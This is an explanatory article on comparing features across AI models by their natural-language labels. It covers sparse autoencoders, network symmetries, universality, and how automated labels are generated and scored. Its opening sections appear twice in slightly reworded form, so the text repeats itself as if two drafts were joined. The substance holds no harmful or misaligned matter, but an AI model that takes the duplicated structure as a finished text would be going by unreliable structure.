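# Matching features across AI models by their natural-language labels

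## Features, labels and the question of whether models share features

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers. Training sets those numbers, and nobody records what each one does. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. Much of this work looks for features, which are properties of the input, such as a curved edge or a word in French, that a network represents in its internal state. Researchers have described features in many networks and often want to know whether two networks have learned the same ones. The easiest way to check is to compare the descriptions.

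Suppose a team studies two language models from different companies, finds in each an internal unit described as "references to coffee", and reports a shared feature. This example is invented, but *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined real units of this kind. For the report to be right, the description must at least fit both units. The team presumably also means that both units respond to the same passages, and perhaps that both models use them in the same way. A description that fits both units doesn't establish either of these further claims.

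The team could also make the opposite mistake. If the second unit's description were "hot caffeinated drinks", comparing the wordings might miss a feature that the models share. Whether the same feature gets the same label is therefore a separate question from whether the same label picks out the same feature, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a labeller that wrote "text" for every unit would always give the same feature the same label, but its labels would not distinguish one feature from another.

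### Neurons, latents and labels

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and its activation is its numerical value on a given token. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a simple case, a neuron whose activation is large at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere. Manipulating this neuron moves the output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons are less clear-cut. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they could find nothing that these had in common. Researchers therefore often look for features in directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. In a layer of two neurons, for example, the direction (0.6,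 0.8) gives the first neuron a weight of 0.6 and the second a weight of 0.8.

The usual tool for finding such directions is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each unit of the SAE is a latent. A latent has an encoder, which sets how strongly it activates, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the sum in that proportion. In notation close to that of Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, the SAE rebuilds a vector of activations $x$ as

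$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_k z_k d_k, \qquad z_k = \max\left(0,\; w_k \cdot (x-b) + \beta_k\right).$$

Here $w_k$ and $\beta_k$ are the encoder of latent $k$, $z_k$ is its activation, $d_k$ is its decoder direction and $b$ is a constant. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained their autoencoders to keep both the reconstruction error and the sum of the latents' activations small. Keeping the sum small leaves most latents at zero on any one token.

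A label is a short natural-language description of what a neuron or latent responds to. A language model now usually writes it from examples of text that activate the unit. For example, Cunningham and colleagues obtained the label "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'".

Researchers can test what a latent does by ablation or steering. Ablation removes the latent's contribution from the activations. If the layer holds (3, 4), and a latent with direction (0.6, 0.8) has an activation of 2, then its contribution is (1.2, 1.6) and ablation leaves (1.8, 2.4). When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a latent that activates on apostrophes, the next token whose prediction weakened most was "s", as in "let's". Steering adds the latent's direction in a chosen amount. Adding five times the same direction turns (3, 4) into (6, 8). Ronge and colleagues describe an example in which researchers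 at the AI company Anthropic held a "transit infrastructure" latent in Claude 3.0 Sonnet at five times its maximum activation. When asked for the best way to a nearby grocery store, the model recommended walking before the change and walking across the bridge after it.

Ablating a latent has no effect on tokens where it is inactive, while steering with it changes the model's activations wherever the researcher applies it. This difference matters when comparing two latents.

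### Why position and direction do not settle it

It would be convenient to look up the same place in both models, but there is no same place. Take one layer and swap neuron 12 with neuron 700, moving along with each all the weights that lead into it and out of it. The network computes exactly what it computed before, as the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains. If neuron $j$ has incoming weights $w_j$, bias $b_j$ and outgoing weights $a_j$, and $\sigma$ is the layer's activation function, then for any reordering $\pi$

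$$\sum_j a_{\pi(j)}\,\sigma\left(w_{\pi(j)} \cdot x + b_{\pi(j)}\right) = \sum_j a_j\,\sigma\left(w_j \cdot x + b_j\right).$$

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so a network trained from another random start is no more likely to have a coffee neuron in slot 12 than in slot 700. The same is true of SAE latents. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared the ablation effects of two independently trained SAEs as unpaired populations, rather than pairing latents by number.

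Raw activation strengths can't be compared directly across models either. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026), which gives the formula above, describes a second way to change a network's weights without changing its function. If doubling a neuron's input doubles its output, one can double its incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights. So an activation of 8 in one model does not count as stronger than an activation of 4 in another. Only the pattern of relative strengths across inputs can be compared between models.

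Directions can't be compared directly across models, for a different reason. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared models including Pythia-70m, whose main internal vector has 512 numbers per token, and Pythia-160m, whose main vector has 768. The angle between vectors of different sizes is undefined. Even if the sizes matched, the directions would not be comparable, because models from separate training runs end up with different axes. Every layer reads from and adds to the main vector, called the residual stream, and no operation in it singles out particular axes. (Barez and colleagues call this a non-privileged basis.) One could rotate the whole space and adjust every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would work the same way with all its directions changed. Models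 may also split the same sentence into different tokens, as Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) had to allow for in *SharedSAE*, so even aligning the inputs takes some work.

Two SAEs on the same layer of the same model share a space, so the angle between their decoder directions can be measured, but it can still be misleading. Li copied SAEs for image models, keeping each latent's decoder direction but giving it another latent's encoder. Each latent pointed in exactly the same direction as its counterpart, yet ablating it never changed the model's output in nearly the same way as ablating the counterpart.

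An English label avoids these problems because it has no width, basis or slot number, and anyone can compare it with a label from any other model. I suspect this explains most of its appeal.

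## Features, labels and the question of whether models share features

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers. Training sets those numbers, and nobody writes down what each one is for. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what they do. Much of this research looks for features, which are properties of the input, such as a curved edge or a word in French, that a network represents in its internal state. Researchers have described features in many networks, and they often want to know whether two networks have learned the same ones. The easiest way to find out is to compare the descriptions.

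Suppose a team finds an internal unit described as "references to coffee" in each of two language models from different companies, and reports a shared feature. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined real units of this kind. For the team's report to be right, the description must at least fit both units. But the team presumably also means that both units respond to the same passages, and perhaps that both models use them for the same purpose. A description that fits both units doesn't establish either claim.

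The team could also miss a feature that the models do share, for example if the second unit's description were "hot caffeinated drinks" and the team compared only the wordings. Giving the same feature the same label is different from using the same label only for the same feature, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other. A labeller that wrote "text" for every unit would always give the same feature the same label, but that label wouldn't distinguish one feature from another.

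### Neurons, latents and labels

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and its activation is the number it takes on a given token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron whose activation is large at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere. Manipulating this neuron moves the output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons don't match a single concept this closely. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports one in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and not to anything the three have in common. Researchers therefore often look for features in directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. In a layer of two neurons, for example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives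 the first neuron a weight of 0.6 and the second a weight of 0.8.

The usual tool for finding such directions is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each unit of the SAE is a latent. A latent has an encoder, which sets how strongly it activates, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the sum in that proportion. In notation close to that of Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, the SAE rebuilds a vector of activations $x$ as

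$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_k z_k d_k, \qquad z_k = \max\left(0,\; w_k \cdot (x-b) + \beta_k\right).$$

Here $w_k$ and $\beta_k$ are the encoder of latent $k$, $z_k$ is its activation, $d_k$ is its decoder direction and $b$ is a constant. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained their autoencoders to keep both the reconstruction error and the sum of the latents' activations small. Keeping the sum small leaves most latents at zero on any one token.

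A label is a short natural-language description of what a neuron or latent responds to. A language model now usually writes the label from examples of text that activate the neuron or latent. One label in the Cunningham study is "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'".

Two kinds of experiment test what a latent does. Ablation removes the latent's contribution from the activations. If the layer holds (3, 4), and a latent with direction (0.6, 0.8) has an activation of 2, then its contribution is (1.2, 1.6) and ablation leaves (1.8, 2.4). When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a latent that activates on apostrophes, the next token whose probability fell most was "s", as in "let's". Steering adds a chosen multiple of the latent's direction to the activations. Adding five times the direction above turns (3, 4) into (6, 8). Ronge and colleagues recount an example from the AI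 company Anthropic, whose researchers held a "transit infrastructure" latent in Claude 3.0 Sonnet at five times its maximum activation. This changed the model's advice for getting to a nearby grocery store from walking to walking across the bridge.

Ablating a latent changes nothing on tokens where the latent is inactive, whereas steering acts wherever the researcher applies it. This difference matters when comparing two latents.

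### Why position and direction do not settle it

It would be convenient to look up the same place in both models, but there is no same place. Take one layer and swap neuron 12 with neuron 700, moving along with each all the weights that lead into it and out of it. The network computes exactly what it computed before, as the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains. If neuron $j$ has incoming weights $w_j$, bias $b_j$ and outgoing weights $a_j$, and $\sigma$ is the layer's activation function, then for any reordering $\pi$

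$$\sum_j a_{\pi(j)}\,\sigma\left(w_{\pi(j)} \cdot x + b_{\pi(j)}\right) = \sum_j a_j\,\sigma\left(w_j \cdot x + b_j\right).$$

This holds because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so there is no reason for training from another random start to put a coffee neuron in slot 12 rather than slot 700. The same is true of SAE latents. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared the ablation effects of two independently trained SAEs as unpaired populations, rather than pairing latents by number.

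Raw activation strengths can't be compared directly across models either. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026), which gives the formula above, describes a second way to change a network's weights without changing its function. If doubling a neuron's input doubles its output, one can double its incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights. An activation of 8 in one model is therefore not "stronger" than an activation of 4 in another, and only the pattern of relative strengths across inputs can be compared.

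Feature directions can't be compared directly across models either. Every layer of a model reads from and adds to the residual stream, its main internal vector for each token. This vector has 512 entries in Pythia-70m and 768 in Pythia-160m, two of the models that Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, and the angle between vectors of different sizes is undefined. Even if the sizes matched, the directions would not be comparable, because no operation in the residual stream singles out particular axes (Barez and colleagues call this a non-privileged basis). One could rotate the whole space, adjust every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and have the same model with its directions pointing elsewhere. Models from separate training runs end up with different axes. They may also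 split the same sentence into different tokens, which Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) had to allow for in *SharedSAE*, so even aligning the inputs takes some work.

Two SAEs on the same layer of the same model share a space, so the angle between their decoder directions can be measured, but it can still mislead. Li made copies of SAEs for image models, keeping each latent's decoder direction but shuffling the encoders among the latents. Each latent pointed in exactly the same direction as its counterpart, yet ablating one never changed the model's output in nearly the same way as ablating the other.

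An English label avoids these problems because it has no width, basis or slot number, so anyone can compare it with a label from any other model. But it keeps only the information about the unit that fits in a short phrase.

### Universality, strong and weak

The broader hypothesis behind the coffee report is universality, the claim that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Olah and colleagues, who stated the hypothesis this way, had seen curve detectors in several image networks and called their own evidence anecdotal. They also recognized that looser evidence could mislead, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies could be highly correlated and still be importantly different features.

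*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes strong and weak forms of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models with similar training. Weak universality holds that common principles underlie what models learn, but that each model implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. The researchers tested this on small networks trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group, as in addition on a clock with 113 hours. The networks consistently learned one algorithm, which turns the two inputs into matrices, multiplies them and reads off the answer. But a group usually has several sets of matrices that work, and which sets a network used, and how many, varied with the random seed. For clock addition the matrices are rotations, and two networks may use rotations of different speeds.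 Chughtai and colleagues consider this compelling evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

Whether those two networks share features depends on how finely one describes the features. "Position on the clock" fits both networks, but "rotation at five times the basic speed" may fit only one. Researchers have not agreed on the right level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) says the field has not clearly defined what kind of structure should be universal, or at what level of abstraction. A few months later, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) re-examined an earlier finding that networks learn quite disjoint circuits for clock addition. It found that the circuits' underlying geometry is equivalent and concluded that universality might be true after all. Results are also mixed in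 larger models. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* studied how models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare numbers, and found a consistent circuit within the Qwen family but qualitatively different circuits in other models.

Whether models share features affects whether findings about one model carry over to others. Olah and colleagues suggest that if universality held in its strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it were mostly false, they would have to study a handful of important models one by one. Ronge and colleagues had no access to Claude's internals, so they tested Anthropic's claims on the open model Llama 3.1. To connect the two models, they assumed weak universality, by which they meant that models under similar constraints arrive at similar features. This is a stronger assumption than the weak universality described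 in Bereska and Gavves (2024), *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, the review from which they took the distinction between strong and weak forms. In the review's weak form, the specific features can vary even with the random seed.

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used a learned map to transfer directions that detect sentiment or answer correctness from one model to others. The directions worked without labelled data from the receiving model, provided the map was trained on the right kind of text. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that models were less similar in late layers. On a similarity measure for whole layers, they scored 0.875 before the point of decision and 0.274 after it, which suggests that findings about how models process input will transfer better than findings about how they reason.

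### Three standards of sameness

"The same feature" can mean at least three things. Two features are a label match if their labels are the same or similar. They are an activation match if they respond to the same inputs with similar relative strength. They are a causal match if removing or amplifying them changes later computation, or the output, in the same way. Ognev and colleagues use similar criteria to evaluate a single SAE that serves several models, checking separately whether the models select the same latents, whether the strengths correlate and whether the meanings agree.

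Three invented latents, one in model A and two in model B, all have the label "references to coffee". Their activations on five passages are as follows.

| Passage | Model A | Model B, first latent | Model B, second latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| She ordered a flat white. | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| He refilled the mug with coffee and added milk. | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Coffee futures rose in New York. | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| The growers pruned the coffee trees. | 1 | 7 | 0.5 |
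| The train left at noon. | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model A's latent and the first latent in model B share only a label, which is accurate for both but too coarse to distinguish them. One responds to coffee as a drink, and the other to coffee as a crop and a commodity. The correlation between them is about −0.6 over these passages, but it would be close to zero over a whole corpus, where both are inactive nearly everywhere.

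The second latent in model B has exactly half the activation of model A's latent on every passage. Their correlation is 1, so the pair is an activation match despite the difference in scale. Ablating each latent just before the word "milk" lowers the probability of "milk" from 40% to 15% in model A but leaves it at 40% in model B, because model B's later layers get the same information from somewhere else. The two latents detect the same thing, but only model A depends on its latent for this prediction.

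Two latents can match causally without meeting the other standards. Suppose that another latent in model B activates on breakfast menus, and that steering with it makes the model write about espresso, as steering with model A's latent does. Steering bypasses the encoder, so the two latents can have the same effect even if they are rarely active on the same text, a difference that ablation would expose.

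### What it takes to represent a concept

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben proposes a definition of representation based on both activations and effects. Under this definition, a part of a model represents a learned concept if it activates on instances of the concept, and if removing or manipulating it takes away or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. For example, a unit represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if the network can no longer solve common addition problems without it.

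The second condition was added because researchers had been content with the first. One well-known method linked as many as 37 units in a single image network to the concept "airplane" because their activations overlapped with the airplanes in the pictures. In follow-up experiments, removing units reduced performance on the class concerned by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben reads this as evidence that the units do not represent their concepts. That may be too quick, since each unit would also be dispensable if all 37 jointly represented the concept. Freiesleben expects, without having measured it, that removing all 37 would do little harm.

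Ronge and colleagues adopt the definition as a working hypothesis for SAE latents. Extended to the coffee report, it means that the two latents share a feature if both represent the same concept in this sense. One gap is that the first condition requires a latent to activate on instances of the concept but does not require it to stay inactive elsewhere, so a latent for all hot drinks would meet the condition for coffee. Another is that somebody has to choose the concept first. Model A's latent is a poor detector of coffee in general, since it misses the futures market and responds only weakly to the trees, but a good detector of coffee as a drink. In practice, the concept used is the one named in the label. As Ronge and colleagues point out, automated labels are based entirely on activations, not on any influence the latent has on the model's behaviour, so they bear directly only on the first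 condition.

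## How a feature gets its label

Researchers used to label features by hand, reading the texts that activated a neuron and looking for what they had in common. Large models have too many neurons for that. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 read the texts and write the labels. They published labels for about 300,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2 XL, according to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023).

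Most later work follows the same procedure, for SAE latents as well as neurons. Researchers run the model on a corpus and pick the texts on which the unit is most active. A language model then describes what these texts have in common, and a score measures how well the description predicts the unit's activity on other texts. Each step loses some information about the unit.

### From activations to a description

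The corpus limits what the label can cover. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) took its activations from web pages for GPT-2 and from a public collection of mixed text for Gemma-2. If a latent also responds to something the corpus doesn't contain, no later step will reveal it.

The choice of examples removes much more. The version that Boggust and colleagues adapted from Bills and colleagues gives the labeller only the five texts that activate the unit most strongly. Another common version gives twenty. Both leave out weaker activations, which often occur on different kinds of text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations are nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker ones include other bridges and monuments. The "transit infrastructure" latent from the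 same model activates weakly on mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use.

Templeton and colleagues are not very worried about this, because the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. That is a reasonable defence of using a label to understand one model, but it works less well for comparisons, since two latents can have the same top five texts and differ on all the texts that activate them less strongly. Some researchers therefore sample from the whole range of activations. According to the literature review in *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), this gives labels that cover more of a unit's behaviour but are less concise.

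Next, the labeller reads the chosen texts. In the version from Bills and colleagues, each token comes with its activation as a number, and the labeller completes the sentence "the main thing this neuron does is find". The twenty-text version marks the activating tokens but doesn't show how large their activations were.

The label often doesn't specify exactly what triggers the feature. Boggust and colleagues distinguish units that respond to the string "color", to any form of the word (such as "colors" or "coloring"), and to any member of the category (such as "red" or "blue"). The label "color" could describe any of the three. It also omits context, such as whether a unit responds to colour words only in political text ("Green Party" but not "green apple").

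Even a longer label can be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues quote "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of the GPT-2 XL labels contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear which foods "pizza and related food items" excludes.

The wording of a feature's label also often changes when the feature is relabelled, even within one model. Boggust and colleagues labelled the same GPT-2 latents five times, each time from a different random sample of activating texts. The five-text method produced identical wording 12.2% of the time, and the twenty-text method never did.

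And since the labeller sees only activations, any effect on the output that the label mentions is a guess from the inputs.

### Scoring a label

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation scoring. A language model receives the label and a text, without the real activations, and predicts how active the unit is on each token. If $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$ and $s_t$ is the predicted one, the score is their correlation,

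$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}},$$

where $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{a}$ are the averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and a score of 0 means that they have no linear relation to them.

Detection scoring poses an easier task. The language model only has to say, for each text, whether it fits the label. Some of the texts activate the unit and the others are random. The score is the balanced accuracy,

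$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating texts accepted}}{\text{activating texts}} + \frac{\text{random texts rejected}}{\text{random texts}}\right),$$

so guessing gives about 0.5. A variant called fuzzing marks particular tokens in the text and asks whether those tokens fit the label.

Both scores compare the unit's own texts with random ones, which makes the test easy to pass. For example, two latents could have the same label even though one is for coffee as a drink and the other is for the coffee trade, like the invented pair from earlier. For simplicity, each text in this example has one activation rather than one per token.

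| Texts | Drink latent | Trade latent | Prediction from the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five about drinking coffee | 10, 9, 9, 8, 8 | 0 on each | 10 on each |
| Five about the coffee trade | 0 on each | 10, 9, 9, 8, 8 | 10 on each |
| Five random texts | 0 on each | 0 on each | 0 on each |

The drink latent gets a simulation score of 0.99 and a detection score of 1 when tested on its own five texts and the five random ones. The trade latent gets the same scores on its own texts, although the two latents are never active together. Latents for espresso machines, for coffee shops or for the word "coffee" in any context would score equally well. If the test of the drink latent used the five trade texts instead of the random ones, the detection score would fall to 0.5 and the simulation score would be undefined, because the prediction would be 10 on every text.

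Random sampling seldom turns up such near neighbours. If one text in a thousand is about the coffee trade, the chance that five random texts include at least one is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%. Huang and colleagues made this argument about the scores from Bills and colleagues, who scored each neuron's label on five top texts and five random ones. In Huang and colleagues' example, a neuron activates only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about "2001" but will usually get a perfect score.

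### Clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness

A single score also can't show how a label is wrong. FADE, an evaluation method from Puri and colleagues, therefore uses four measures, each from 0 to 1.

Clarity measures whether one can activate the unit by writing text that fits the label. A language model writes such texts, and the researchers compare the unit's activations on them with its activations on random texts. If $P$ is the share of pairs, one written text and one random text, in which the written text activates the unit more, then

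$$\text{clarity} = |2P - 1|.$$

If the written text wins in 90% of pairs, clarity is 0.8.

Responsiveness applies the same formula to natural text. The researchers draw texts from the top of the unit's activation range and from lower down, and a language model rates whether each one expresses the concept in the label. They discard texts that only partly express it, then calculate how often a text with the concept activates the unit more than a text without it.

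Purity uses the same ratings but focuses on the strongest activations, asking whether other concepts also produce them. The researchers rank the texts by activation and go down the list. At each point $j$, the precision $p_j$ is the share of texts so far that express the concept, and the recall $r_j$ is the share of all concept texts already reached. Purity is the average precision,

$$\text{purity} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j.$$

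The two measures can differ widely. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 texts express the concept, and that 10 unrelated texts activate the unit more strongly than any of them. The concept texts still outrank 980 of the other 990, so responsiveness is 0.98. But purity is only 0.33, because the 10 texts that activate the unit most strongly are unrelated to the label.

Faithfulness concerns the output. The model continues random texts while the researchers multiply the unit's activation by various factors, and a language model judges how many continuations express the concept. With $R_0$ as the share when the activation is zero and $R_{\max}$ as the highest share at any factor,

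$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\, 0)}{1 - R_0}.$$

Raising the share from 2% to 30% gives a faithfulness of about 0.29. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that a unit can score zero if it suppresses a concept.

Clarity is the measure most likely to expose a label that is too broad. Puri and colleagues describe a unit that is labelled "belt" but responds to the expression "under someone's belt". Its responsiveness and purity are high because the natural texts that activate it do mention belts, if only figuratively. Its clarity is low because a language model asked to write about belts writes about clothing, which doesn't activate the unit. But the result depends on what the language model writes. Given the label "references to coffee", it might write only about coffee as a drink, and a latent that responds only to the drink would pass. Templeton and colleagues had a similar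 problem. They could rate how well the texts that activated a latent fitted its label, but they had no rigorous way to test whether the latent activated on all text that fitted, because it is hard to generate an unbiased sample of such text.

High simulation scores don't guarantee good results on the other measures. Puri and colleagues examined 1,000 units in Llama 3.1. The 10% with the best simulation scores had only slightly above-average clarity and responsiveness, and below-average purity.

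### Early tests of labels

People who label by hand can look at more examples and revise a first impression. In 2023 they still did better than GPT-4, as OpenAI acknowledged in an announcement that AI Singapore (2024) reposted. But they usually start from the same kind of evidence, a short list of top examples, and they see patterns easily.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, measured how often annotators found patterns in sets of ten sentences. Two annotators looked at each set without being told whether its sentences were the ones that activated a neuron most strongly or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets and 14% of the random sets. In another 38% of the random sets, only one of the two found a pattern. Some annotators reported nearly three times as many patterns per set as others.

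The patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated the neurons were mostly real, but they depended on the corpus. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model, responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and its top sentences from novels described characters taking a document or a walkie-talkie out of a case or a coat. Across four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They found patterns just as often for random directions in the same layer. So a clear theme among the top examples is weak evidence that the model uses that particular neuron or direction for anything.

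Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the corpora, which occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction in one region tend to resemble each other, and they differ from the furthest sentences in another region. They advise testing every interpretation on several datasets.

Huang and colleagues then tested the GPT-4 labels. They took 300 neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8, a level that only 0.6% of the neurons reached. For each neuron, a language model listed words and phrases that fitted the label and put them in sentences. The researchers also searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and checked whether these fitted the label. Precision, the share of fitting strings that activated the neuron, was 0.64. Recall, the share of activating strings that fitted, was 0.50. For example, a neuron labeled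 "days of the week" was active on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday, and also on a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 neurons, a higher simulation score did not go with better precision and recall (the correlation was −0.1).

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels identified neurons that the model used. To check whether some neurons carry the year, for example, one can give the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but set those neurons to the values they have when the prompt says 2000. If the neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. The researchers ran tests of this kind on tasks such as converting miles to kilometres and naming capital cities. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had no more effect than neurons chosen at random, though neurons with labels about numbers did better. Choosing neurons by their activations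 on the relevant words worked far better on every task, so the activations contained useful information that was missing from the labels.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, because they concern single neurons in old models and the labellers have since improved. Templeton and colleagues also compared random samples of SAE latents and neurons, and found that the latents were easier to describe on average.

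### The Serbian study

Newer labels are still unreliable for inputs unlike those used to generate them. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested labels for SAE latents in Gemma-3-27B on Serbian, which is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Software can convert between the two without loss, so a sentence can change script while keeping the same language, wording and meaning. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts, along with paraphrases checked by native speakers, and recorded which latents were active at the last token of each.

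Karne first compared the sets of latents active on two texts using the Jaccard index, which is the number active on both divided by the number active on at least one. English sentences and their Russian paraphrases had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences in the two languages. The overlap between the two Serbian scripts was 0.73. Many latents evidently respond to meaning regardless of language.

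Karne next tested the labels, using latents that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels named a topic rather than a script or a word form. If its label is accurate, such a latent should also be active on other versions of the sentence. In layer 53, the deepest layer tested, the latents were inactive on 7.3% of the English paraphrases and 30.1% of the Serbian versions. In layer 16 the gap was smaller, with 14.8% for English and 21.0% for Serbian. The latents in layer 53 were also inactive on more of the Serbian versions in Cyrillic script (34.6%) than in Latin script (25.6%). For example, one latent with the label "musical instruments" was active on a sentence about bowing technique in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian.

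The fourfold difference probably overstates how much worse the labels do in Serbian. The English paraphrases came from sentences on which the latents were already known to be active, so Karne treats the gap between languages as an upper bound. (The comparison between the two scripts doesn't have this problem.) A latent that was active earlier in the Serbian sentence but not at its last token also counts as a miss.

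Karne also inspected 60 of the misses by hand. In 92% of them, the label at least partly fitted the latent's top examples, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. In the other cases, the latent had responded in English and Russian to something its label didn't mention. For instance, a latent labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on a sentence about negotiations with prisoners. So some misses come from latents that don't respond to their concept in Serbian, and others from labels that were incomplete in every language.

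Some latents don't have this weakness. Templeton and colleagues tested their Golden Gate Bridge latent on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages. In each language, it had the highest average activation of any latent. But an English label doesn't indicate which latents respond across languages. Two models trained on different amounts of Serbian could have latents that share a label but respond to considerably different text.

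### Attempts at finer labels

To address the vagueness of English, Boggust and colleagues write labels in a notation called semantic regexes. A label in this notation states whether a latent responds to an exact string, any form of a word or a category, and it can add a context such as politics. This restores much of the information about the exact trigger that English labels lose, and some about context. The notation did about as well as English labels in accuracy tests, and repeated labelling of the same latent gave an identical result 33.6% of the time.

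For example, two latents in different layers of Gemma-2 both activate on the token "Advertisement". Their English labels were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", but their labels in the notation were identical. Labels in the notation can still be misleading. A latent for famous musicians such as Taylor Swift was labelled with the category "musician", which wrongly implies that it would respond to "guitarist". The labeller is also still given only the ten strongest examples, so its labels don't account for weak activations.

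Another approach gives a unit with several triggers more than one description. In *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), one language-model agent lists every pattern it can find in a neuron's strongest examples. Other agents break this list into single conditions and group those with similar meanings. A final agent rewrites each group's description over several rounds, using the description's score on held-out text as feedback. Neurons in three models averaged 2.2 to 5.5 descriptions, depending on the model and layer, and the rewriting raised the correlation with real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10. This method recovers triggers that a single label would blur together or omit. But the descriptions still come only from strong activations and don't cover the neuron's effect on the output.

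Output-based descriptions cover a feature's effect on the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) gave the labeller evidence about this effect as well as about what activates the feature. According to Puri and colleagues, the combination produced more accurate descriptions that did better in causal tests. Puri and colleagues also tried a method that ignores activations and labels a feature by the tokens it makes more likely, so the label describes the feature's effect but not what triggers it. These labels scored higher on faithfulness than labels from activating texts (0.29 against 0.21) but lower on clarity (0.38 against 0.57).

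If a latent activates on question marks and makes the word "yes" more likely, one method might label it "questions" and another might label it "agreement". Comparing the two labels would not show that they describe the same latent.

In May 2026 Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for describing activation vectors directly instead of labeling latents. The method uses two language models. The first turns a single activation vector from the residual stream into a text description, and the second turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original, so the description has to preserve as much of the vector's content as possible.

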